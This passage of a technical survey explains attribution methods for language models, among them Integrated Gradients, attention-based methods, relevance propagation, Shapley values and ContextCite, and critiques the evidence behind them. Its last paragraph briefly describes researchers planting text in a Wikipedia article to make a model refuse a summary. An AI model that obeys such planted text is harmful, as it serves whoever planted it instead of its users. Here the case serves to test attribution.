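The straight line is not the only way from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues show that a path integral of the gradients satisfies completeness for any smooth path, but different paths can divide the total differently. In the sentiment example:

| Path | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| both words increase together | −2.25 | +0.25 | −2 |
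| "not" increases first, then "good" | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| "good" increases first, then "not" | −4 | +2 | −2 |

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defend the straight line from the baseline to the input because it is the simplest path and the only single path that treats symmetric features equally. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they always get the same score. Sarpong and Commey consider such proofs a good argument for Integrated Gradients, but point out that each proof fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

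With text, there is a further problem. Halfway between the zero vector and the embedding of "good" is a point that doesn't belong to any word, and the model has never had to produce sensible output for it. The scores depend on what happens there. Suppose that the sentiment model computed a slightly different function:

$$g(a, b) = -0.5a + 2b - 3.5a^2b$$

It gives the same output as $f$ for all four texts, because $a^2 = a$ when $a$ is 0 or 1. Yet Integrated Gradients gives "good" about +0.83 under $g$, compared with +0.25 under $f$, and gives "not" about −2.83 instead of −2.25. The attributions differ only because Integrated Gradients also uses gradients at inputs between 0 and 1, which don't correspond to any text.

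Researchers have tried other paths for this reason. Nguyen cites Discretized Integrated Gradients (2021) and Sequential Integrated Gradients (2023) as showing that a different path changes the scores. Bau Lab describes a later version, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, which follows a curved path that stays closer to the embeddings of real words, and recommends it for language tasks. Staying near real words probably reduces how much of the path lies in regions where the model's behaviour is arbitrary, but it cannot remove the problem, because the embeddings of real words are separate points and any continuous path has to cross the gaps between them.

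### Models that switch between subnetworks

Integrated Gradients also assumes that the output changes smoothly along the path, apart from occasional kinks like the one in $\min(1, x)$. Many large models break this assumption. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token only to the few experts it scores highest. As the embeddings move along the path, the router can switch to different experts, which can make the output jump.

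Gradients do not reflect jumps in a function's output. For example, a function that is 0 below $x = 0.5$ and 1 above it has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the gradient is undefined. Integrated Gradients from 0 to 1 therefore gives $x$ a score of 0, even though the output rises by 1.

Nguyen measured the effect in OLMoE-1B-7B, using 60 questions. The measure was the completeness residual, the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the target, as a percentage of that change. In one version, the router made a new selection of experts at every point on the path. In the other, Nguyen froze the selection that the router had made for the real input, so that only the weighting of those experts could vary. The median residuals were:

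| Steps | Routing recomputed | Routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

When routing was recomputed, going from 20 to 50 steps more than doubled the error, so the usual advice to add steps until the sum is right did not work. Freezing the expert selection lowered the residual for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200. Nguyen also ran the code on a linear model and recovered the exact scores, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. Smaller trials on two other mixture-of-experts models showed the same general pattern, although freezing did not bring the residual close to zero in those either.

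Scores computed with a frozen expert selection leave out a word's influence on which experts process later tokens, even when that influence is the main reason the word matters. The ranking of the words can still be useful when the residual is large. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, the ranking did better than random orderings for 91% of the explained tokens, and the size of the residual was a poor predictor of which rankings did well. The scores may still show which words mattered most, but a statement such as "this sentence accounts for 30% of the result" needs completeness to hold at least approximately.

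### Three methods from 2026

Several recent methods keep the gradient but give up the path. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, combine gradients with attention, the mechanism through which a language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each attention layer, every earlier token $i$ has an attention weight $\lambda_i$, which determines how much of its information passes on, and a value vector $v_i$, which is that information. Grad-ELLM multiplies both by the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's output $o$:

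$$H_i = \max\left(0, \; \sum_c \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c} \, \lambda_i \, v_{ic}\right)$$

In Grad-ELLM, a token scores highly if it passes on a lot of information of a kind that raises the logit. Huang and Chan combine the results from up to 32 layers and replace the usual attention weights, which tend to concentrate on a few tokens, with a more even version. In a film review that the model classified as negative, Grad-ELLM highlighted "very little positive", whereas attention weights alone highlighted only "positive".

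The formula sets negative scores to zero, so a heatmap from Grad-ELLM cannot show the words that counted against the output. The test results also only partly support the paper's claim of consistently superior faithfulness. Huang and Chan compared Grad-ELLM with eight alternatives on five datasets, using two metrics. Both metrics blank out words at random, with probabilities based on their scores, while controlling how many words remain. On Llama, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both metrics, but random scores came second on both. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM led on one metric, but random scores beat it on the other, 0.548 to 0.491. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral spreads its reliance over many words, but they did not test this. Since random scores beat most established methods, the results may reflect how the metrics work more than how faithful the methods are.

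Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient itself changes. The table of all second derivatives is called the Hessian. The score for a token is

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i \, (\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that leads to the target, and $S_i$ measures the second derivatives with respect to the token's embedding. $I_i$ is the change in the next-token probabilities when the token is masked, which makes HETA partly a perturbation method. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 by default. All the terms are zero or positive, so the score doesn't show whether a token makes the target more or less likely.

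Pramanik and colleagues motivate their use of second derivatives with an example in which gradients fail. The function $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ is flat around the input (0, 0), so its gradient there is zero, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would raise the output. Integrated Gradients with the baseline (−1, −1) also gives zero. This is correct for what the method measures, because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, which leaves no change to attribute. The second derivatives at (0, 0) are also zero, so they don't help here either. They are more useful for smooth functions, which bend gradually and are rarely completely flat.

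The HETA paper reports that HETA beat nine other methods by a wide margin on three public datasets. The paper also tests the methods on 2,000 constructed paragraphs, each joining part of a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. The metric is the share of the attribution on the relevant words of the science passage minus the share on the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10, while Integrated Gradients scored below zero on all four models. By the paper's definition, the shares add up to 1, so no method could score above 1, and the reported numbers must be on some other scale. Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, labelled the relevant words, although the results table's caption describes the labels as human. These problems leave the size of HETA's advantage uncertain until someone else repeats the tests.

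Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, return to the simplest score, the norm of the gradient, and change the target instead. They offer three versions:

- Semantic Scope explains the logit of one chosen token. In an example with a small Llama model, the word "Columbia" had the most influence on the prediction that a person was "liberal", and "the South" on the prediction "conservative".
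- Fisher Scope explains the whole distribution over possible next tokens. It finds the change to the model's final internal state that would shift the distribution most, and scores each input token by how strongly it can push the state that way. This is useful in translation, where several different words may be good continuations.
- Temperature Scope explains how confident the model is. The final internal state is a list of numbers, and doubling its length doubles every logit. Two tokens with logits of 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73% and 27% if there are no others, and doubling the logits turns these into 88% and 12%. The method scores each input token by its effect on that length.

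Liu and colleagues tested the methods on six models and two datasets by removing tokens according to their scores. They report that Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope significantly outperformed established gradient-based methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. For explanations, it may matter more that a user's question can be about certainty rather than about a word. If a patient asks why a chatbot sounded so sure, Temperature Scope has a more suitable target than the logit of any single token, at least for the confidence of one next-token prediction. But all three versions use the gradient only at the actual input, so they can miss influence that has levelled off, and none of them gives signed scores.

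### Forward and backward passes

The cost depends mainly on how many times the model has to run. For one target, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Computation | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | never negative |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | signed |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step, often 20 to 300 steps | signed |
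| Grad-ELLM | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | never negative |
| HETA | 1 forward pass per masked token, plus second-derivative calculations for each token | never negative |
| Jacobian Scopes | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | never negative |

Of these methods, only HETA needs more passes as the prompt gets longer. Pramanik and colleagues list its running time and memory use as limitations. To reduce both, they approximate the Hessian within windows of 512 tokens, and for a model with 70 billion parameters they calculate second derivatives only in the last six layers.

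The length of the answer can matter even more if each token gets its own heatmap. With 50 steps, Integrated Gradients needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes for one token, and 5,000 of each for an answer of 100 tokens if the software handles the tokens one by one. If the target is the log-probability of the whole answer, 50 of each are enough, because the model can process all the answer's tokens in a single pass. Captum offers both kinds of target for its gradient methods. The whole-answer target produces only one heatmap, which would not help the office worker who wants to trace one figure in a summary.

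## Attention weights and relevance propagation

Integrated Gradients needs only a function with gradients, so it works on many kinds of network. Other attribution methods use the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. Grad-ELLM, for example, combines gradients with attention weights. Researchers have also used attention weights on their own, because these weights closely resemble attribution scores.

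### What an attention weight is

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query $q$ of the current token with the key $k_i$ of every token it can draw on, and each comparison produces a match score $m_i$. A softmax turns the match scores into attention weights $a_i$. The output $o$ is the sum of the values $v_i$, each multiplied by its weight:

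$$m_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{m_i}}{\sum_j e^{m_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. For example, match scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%.

The 67% comes from one attention calculation, so it doesn't establish the first token's share of the credit. Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, in separate units called "heads". A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 weights for every pair of tokens, and an attention heatmap shows only one of them or some average. People may still read the weights as shares of credit because they are never negative, add up to 1, and require no extra computation.

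### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on simpler models, LSTMs (an older type of network that processes a text word by word) with a single attention layer on top. Each text therefore had only one set of weights to interpret.

Jain and Wallace base their argument on two premises. The first is that a valid explanation should be consistent with other measures of importance, but they found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based scores. The second is that an explanation should be exclusive, meaning that if the weights explain a prediction, very different weights should not produce the same one. They tested this by shuffling the weights at random and by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. They easily found such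 alternatives on many datasets. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes a related result by Serrano and Smith (2019), who set the highest attention weight to zero and often saw no change in the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on consistency but rejected the test of exclusivity. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights directly, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. Film reviews in one dataset average 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to lead to the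 same result.

They proposed four tests of their own:

- They gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets, this hardly reduced accuracy, which makes those datasets poor evidence for either side. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they wrote.
- They trained the same model from eight random starting points, to see how much attention varies without any manipulation. On one medical dataset, the weights for negative cases already varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternatives looked less remarkable.
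- They trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked, with little or no loss of accuracy, but the new weights were less extreme than those that Jain and Wallace had found text by text.
- They fixed the attention weights in a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation, and measured how well that model learned the task.

The last test gave the strongest support for attention. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

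| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| from the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on every dataset, and the imitating model's weights were much worse on three of the four. Attention weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But the test measures how useful the weights are to a different model, which is weaker evidence about what drove the original model's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their imitating models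 should make researchers cautious about claiming faithfulness. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that neither side has definitive theoretical support.

Researchers still present attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention over the sentences of a court case to explain which laws a model considers relevant. To support this, it removes the sentences with the highest weights and checks whether the predictions change. The evidence about which sentences mattered then comes from the removals, and the weights only suggest which sentences to remove.

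### What the weights leave out

A token's effect depends on its value as well as its attention weight. Suppose that a head draws on two tokens, and that each value is a single number:

| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |

Token A has four times the weight of token B, but B contributes more to the output. If B's value were −6, B would push the output down, but its weight wouldn't reflect this because attention weights are never negative. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a correction by Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) that accounts for the size of the transformed values. Another option is to combine each weight with its gradient, which Serrano and Smith found ranked words better than the weight alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*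 (2021).

Attention is also only one part of a transformer layer. Feed-forward layers process each token's numbers separately and can amplify or cancel what attention has brought in. Residual connections carry each token's numbers around the attention layer and add them to its output, so information can reach the next layer without being reflected in any attention weight.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that was told not to use a particular word, and compared cases in which it obeyed with cases in which it used the word anyway. In the situations that produced most of the failures, the average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both groups. Attention to the forbidden word inside the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. Averaging over heads could hide a difference in a few of them, but a typical attention heatmap would look the same whether or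 not the model obeyed.

### Attention rollout and attention sinks

In later layers, attention weights also become harder to connect to particular words, because earlier layers have already mixed information between positions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. If $A^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, often averaged over heads, rollout multiplies the tables together:

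$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)} \, \tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

The calculation starts with the identity matrix, in which each token depends only on itself. Versions that account for residual connections mix some of the identity matrix into every layer's table of attention weights.

Take three tokens and two layers, with invented weights. In the second layer, the third token gives weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to the three positions, so the second token appears to matter most. But in the first layer, the second position took 60% of its information from the first token and 40% from itself. The third position took 20%, 30% and 50% from the three tokens. Rollout gives the first token

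$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

The second token gets 0.34 and the third 0.10. Most of the credit has moved to the first token.

Rollout still ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. Its map also isn't specific to a target output. The attention weights, and therefore the map, are the same whether the question is why the model wrote "noir" or why it did not write "blanc".

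In a model that writes from left to right, rollout tends to favour the start of the text because the first token can attend only to itself. Any credit that reaches that token stays there, and more arrives with each layer. Attention sinks make this worse. These are tokens, often the first in the text, that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. The weights in a head must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and the model can put the unneeded weight on a sink whose value is close to zero.

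A sink can be important without contributing any content. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.8 and two ordinary tokens have 0.1 each. Removing the sink causes the softmax to raise the other two weights to 0.5, five times their previous size. Leave-one-out could then give the sink a high score because its removal disrupts the head. A loan applicant would learn nothing useful from a brightly coloured marker at the start of the text, whether the colour came from attention or leave-one-out.

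Attention weights can still be useful when an attribution method builds on them. AT2 uses the effects of removing parts of the input to learn how much each head's weights should count.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, includes the parts of the network that attention leaves out. It starts with the score to explain, usually a logit, and treats it as an amount of "relevance" to divide up. Moving backwards through the network, it distributes each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, until all the relevance has reached the input tokens. The total is supposed to stay the same at every layer:

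$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \cdots = \text{logit}$$

For a linear layer, where each unit $j$ adds up inputs $x_i$ multiplied by weights $w_{ij}$, the usual method is the epsilon rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_k x_k w_{kj}$$

Each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs contribute +6 and −2 to a unit, its output is 4. If the unit has a relevance of 8, the inputs receive +12 and −4, which add up to 8.

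The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents extreme scores when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9, a relevance of 1 would become +50 and −49. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 halves these to +25 and −24.5, but they sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. In practice, $\varepsilon$ is much smaller, and the loss matters only when the output is close to zero. Biases, the constant terms in the network, can also absorb some relevance.

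In a linear network without biases, LRP scores equal leave-one-out scores if removing an input means setting it to zero. LRP needs further rules for the nonlinear parts of a language model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the common choices. Relevance passes unchanged through activation functions, which transform one number at a time. In normalization layers, which rescale a token's numbers, LRP treats the scaling factor as a constant. These simplifications let LRP run in about the same time as gradient times input.

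LRP scores add up to the logit, whereas Integrated Gradients scores add up to a difference from a baseline. The zero point of a logit is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Using the difference between two logits as a contrastive target removes this problem. Arras and colleagues, for instance, did this for two forms of a verb.

### Two ways to pass relevance through attention

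Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input, so there is no obvious way to divide credit for the output between them.

CP-LRP, introduced by Ali and colleagues in 2022, holds the attention weights constant and passes all the relevance through the values, so the queries and keys get none. In the example with tokens A and B, a relevance of 2 is split into 0.8 for A's value and 1.2 for B's. If the word "capital" in a question directs attention to "Paris" in a passage, CP-LRP can credit "Paris" but gives "capital" no credit for directing attention there.

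Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP (2024) to include this influence. It splits the relevance of each product equally, so A's value and A's weight get 0.4 each, and B's value and B's weight get 0.6 each. The relevance $R_{a_i}$ of the weights then has to pass back through the softmax to the match scores, for which AttnLRP uses the rule

$$R_{m_i} = m_i \left( R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_j R_{a_j} \right)$$

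Finally, AttnLRP divides the relevance of each match score equally between the query and the key.

In the example, match scores of about 1.39 and 0 would produce the weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The rule gives A's match score a relevance of 1.39 × (0.4 − 0.8) ≈ −0.55, and B's a relevance of 0. The negative sign makes sense because a closer match with A would take weight away from B, which has the larger value. The weights had a total relevance of 1, but the match scores have a total of −0.55, so this step does not conserve relevance. Arras and colleagues point this out and explain that a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally, but the example contradicts this for the softmax rule.

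A method's first place in the paper that introduced it is weak evidence that it is the best one available. AttnLRP outperformed CP-LRP and a range of attention-based and gradient-based methods in its own paper, but CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit had also outperformed their competitors in theirs. Nobody had compared ALTI-Logit, another method that divides up the logit, with LRP before Arras and colleagues did.

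### One function, two sets of scores

You et al. show that AttnLRP can give different attributions for two networks that always produce the same output for the same input. This violates implementation invariance, a requirement from the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients.

Their example is the function $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. A program can calculate it as $(x_1 x_2) x_3$ or as $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$. For $(x_1 x_2) x_3$, the equal split gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1 x_2$, which then splits into 6 and 6. The other grouping gives 12 to $x_1$ instead:

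| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(x_1 x_2) x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Suppose a model multiplies its inputs together and outputs 24. Setting any input to zero makes the output zero, so leave-one-out gives each input 24. Integrated Gradients divides the 24 equally among the inputs. The equal-split rule in relevance propagation instead divides relevance equally at each multiplication, so it is the only one of the three whose result depends on how the multiplications are grouped.

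You et al. found the same problem in a small attention network without a softmax, trained to recognize handwritten digits. They ran it with two orders of multiplication that computed the same function, but the AttnLRP scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. For both versions, the correlation between AttnLRP and leave-one-out scores was close to zero. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for the two versions, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance does not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

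An ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, so a programmer can't regroup them in this way. Standard attention may have a similar problem, though You and colleagues only suggest this. Even so, the example shows that the scores depend partly on how someone wrote the network, which a person can't tell from looking at a heatmap.

### Conflicting tests on BERT

You et al. also compared the two treatments of attention in BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text at once and does not generate answers from left to right. They used versions trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, on single sentences from SST and full reviews from IMDB.

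The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out. It also shows a removal gap from deletion tests, which compare what happens when the least relevant tokens go first with what happens when the most relevant go first. A larger gap is better:

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
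| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, but the two methods were almost level on IMDB. You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on insertion and deletion tests, but in their results it was slightly worse on SST and better on IMDB.

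To find out where the softmax rule did the most harm, they held the attention weights constant in only some of BERT's twelve layers. On SST, doing this in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55. They conclude that the rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers, and suggest that its linear approximation fails when attention is spread evenly and removing one word would have a large effect. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well, since holding the weights constant in just the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

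Leave-one-out had a smaller removal gap than either LRP method on both datasets. A method can therefore become more similar to leave-one-out and do worse on removal tests. Redundant words are one likely reason. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", removing either one may change little, so leave-one-out gives both a low score. A removal test eventually deletes both, so a method that ranked them highly does better. On IMDB, the removal tests also deleted tokens in blocks of 16, whereas leave-one-out scored one token at a time.

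Which result matters more depends on the user's question. If a patient wants to know whether mentioning a medicine made any difference, agreement with leave-one-out is the better guide, because the question is about removing that one mention. For someone who wants all the evidence behind a classification, the effect of removing several words together matters more.

It is unclear how far these results apply to decoder models, the larger, text-generating models behind chatbots. The study by You and colleagues lists the restriction to BERT and small networks as a limitation. Arras and colleagues included GPT-2 and Llama 3 in their comparison of LRP methods, but their standard was whether relevance fell on the subject of a verb, not leave-one-out.

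### Word positions and new architectures

Later work has extended LRP without settling how to treat attention. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions ignore the relevance of word positions. Attention alone does not register word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some models add a position number to each number in the embedding. If the word contributes 3 and the position 1, the epsilon rule divides a relevance of 8 into 6 for the word and 2 for the position, and earlier methods lose the 2. Llama models instead rotate the queries and keys at every layer, by angles that depend on position. Bakish and colleagues' method, PA-LRP, collects positional relevance from each layer and adds it to the token's score.

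PA-LRP did slightly better than AttnLRP in removal tests on decoder models. On a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, trained to classify film reviews, PA-LRP scored 0.796 on one measure and AttnLRP scored 0.779. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3, PA-LRP scored 0.377 and AttnLRP 0.365, while positional relevance alone reached 0.374. However, PA-LRP adds up only the positive parts of the relevance, separately for each layer. When Bakish and colleagues turned off this way of combining layers for Llama 2, the score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP. The improvement therefore depends on how PA-LRP combines the layers, not just on including positions. Like Grad-ELLM, PA-LRP leaves out the evidence against an output.

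Existing LRP tools need custom code for each type of model, so a new architecture may have no working version. To address this, *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and follows the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients. That record lacks some of the numbers LRP needs. For example, the inputs to an addition don't affect its gradient, so the software does not store them. DynamicLRP postpones such steps until it can recover the missing numbers from elsewhere in the network. Its rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

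Coverage shows that the method can run on a model, not that its scores are faithful. For text, Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on two question-answering models. The highest-scoring token was part of the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. These answers are passages in the source text, so a method can pass this test by highlighting the answer without identifying the words that led the model to choose it. DynamicLRP's scores also still depend on how a network groups its multiplications, because the method follows the operations in the order the network carries them out.

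## Methods that remove or alter parts of the input

Scores from relevance propagation can depend on how a programmer arranged the network's calculations. Perturbation methods avoid this because they compare only the model's outputs for the original input and for altered versions of it. Anyone who can make the same change and run the model can check the result.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest perturbation method removes one part at a time and keeps the rest:

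$$\phi_i = s(x) - s(x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the input without part $i$. In the two-word sentiment example, the scores are −4 for "not" and −1.5 for "good". They add up to −5.5 instead of −2 because both include the interaction between the words, so the sum counts it twice.

Leave-one-out can also understate the importance of a sentence. Suppose a patient writes "I have had chest pain since Monday" and, further down, "The pain in my chest is still there", and a chatbot's urgency score is 1 if the message contains at least one of these sentences and 0 otherwise. Removing either sentence alone leaves the score at 1, so each gets an attribution of 0. A heatmap would suggest that neither sentence mattered, even though removing both would lower the score to 0.

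### Shapley values

The Shapley value addresses both problems by measuring each part's effect from more than one starting point. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among the players in a game. For text, the parts are added one at a time to an empty input, and the Shapley value of part $i$ is the change in the target when part $i$ is added, averaged over every possible order.

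Two words can be added in two orders. "Not" changes the score by −0.5 if it comes first and by −4 if it comes after "good", so its Shapley value is the average, −2.25. "Good" changes the score by +2 if it comes first and by −1.5 if it comes after "not", so its Shapley value is +0.25. For the patient's message, whichever sentence comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

The general formula groups together the orders that have the same effect:

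$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \big( s(S \cup \{i\}) - s(S) \big)$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, and $S$ is a set of parts already present when part $i$ is added. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. In every order, the changes add up to the difference between the full text and the empty one. The scores are averages of these changes, so they add up to the same difference and satisfy completeness.

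The Shapley values for "not good" match those from Integrated Gradients, but they depend only on the model's outputs for the four real texts, not on its behavior at points between words.

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of present and absent parts, so an input with $n$ parts requires $2^n$ runs. The two words in the example require four runs, 20 sentences require about a million, and 100 sentences require about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion runs per second. In practice, software averages over a random sample of orders, which takes roughly $n$ runs per order.

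A sentence can have a Shapley value of 0.5 even if deleting it would not change the model's output. The patient could delete either mention of chest pain and get the same advice.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

Another way to avoid running every version is to run a few and fit a simple model that predicts the rest. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, does this with a linear surrogate model:

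$$\hat{s}(v) = b + w_1 v_1 + \cdots + w_n v_n$$

Each $v_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. LIME removes random sets of parts, records the real model's output for each altered input, and chooses the weights that best reproduce those outputs. Inputs more similar to the original count more in the fit. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score for part $i$.

LIME's authors picked their measure of similarity by judgement. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular choice makes the fitted weights equal to the Shapley values, and the resulting method is KernelSHAP. If $|v|$ is the number of parts present, an altered input counts with the weight

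$$\pi(v) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|v|} \, |v| \, (n - |v|)}$$

With four parts, a text that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a text that keeps two has 0.125. Nearly empty and nearly full texts get the most weight because they show the effect of a single part most clearly. The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full text, so in practice the surrogate has to match the model exactly on those two texts.

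This is enough to solve the sentiment example by hand. The surrogate must give 0 for the empty text and −2 for "not good", so its two weights must add up to −2. The model outputs −0.5 for "not" alone and +2 for "good" alone, which add up to 1.5, or 3.5 too high. The closest fit lowers each by 1.75, giving weights of −2.25 for "not" and +0.25 for "good", which are their Shapley values.

The same surrogate predicts +0.25 for "good" on its own, but the model's actual output is +2. A straight-line model has no term for the interaction between the words, so it cannot predict the output correctly for all four texts. With a longer input, a developer can leave some altered versions out of the fit and check how well the surrogate predicts the model's output on them.

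### ContextCite

*ContextCite* adapts this approach to chatbots that answer questions about documents. The method explains an answer the model has already written, and works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Choose a random version of the context, in which each sentence has a 50% chance of staying.
3. Delete the other sentences and compute the probability $p$ that the model would give the original answer to the same question.
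4. Convert this probability to log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 32 times.
6. Fit a linear surrogate to the results, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero.
7. Read the weights as attribution scores.

Step 4 matters because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1, while a straight line can. Log-odds have no such limits. They are 0 at a probability of 50%, about 4.6 at 99% and about −4.6 at 1%. They also let the scores be read as changes in odds. If a sentence has a weight of 2, including it multiplies the odds of the answer by $e^2$, or about 7, according to the surrogate.

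To explain one statement instead of a whole answer, the software replaces $p$ with the probability of that statement given everything the model wrote before it. This is prompt-conditioned attribution in Nguyen's terms, and it has the limits of that setting. For example, if an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may get no source because the first already supplies the year.

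In the paper's main example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 random versions were enough to fit the surrogate. An ordinary regression could not determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but the penalty in step 6 makes this possible if only a few sentences matter. If $k$ of $d$ sentences affect the answer, the number of versions needed is roughly proportional to $k \log d$. Going from 100 sentences to 200 therefore requires only about 15% more versions, whereas doubling the number of sentences that matter requires about twice as many. Two sentences had most of the influence on the Antarctica answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear model described it well.

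In one of the paper's tests, the researchers planted a string of text in a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make the small model Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. When the researchers removed the planted text, the model still refused.

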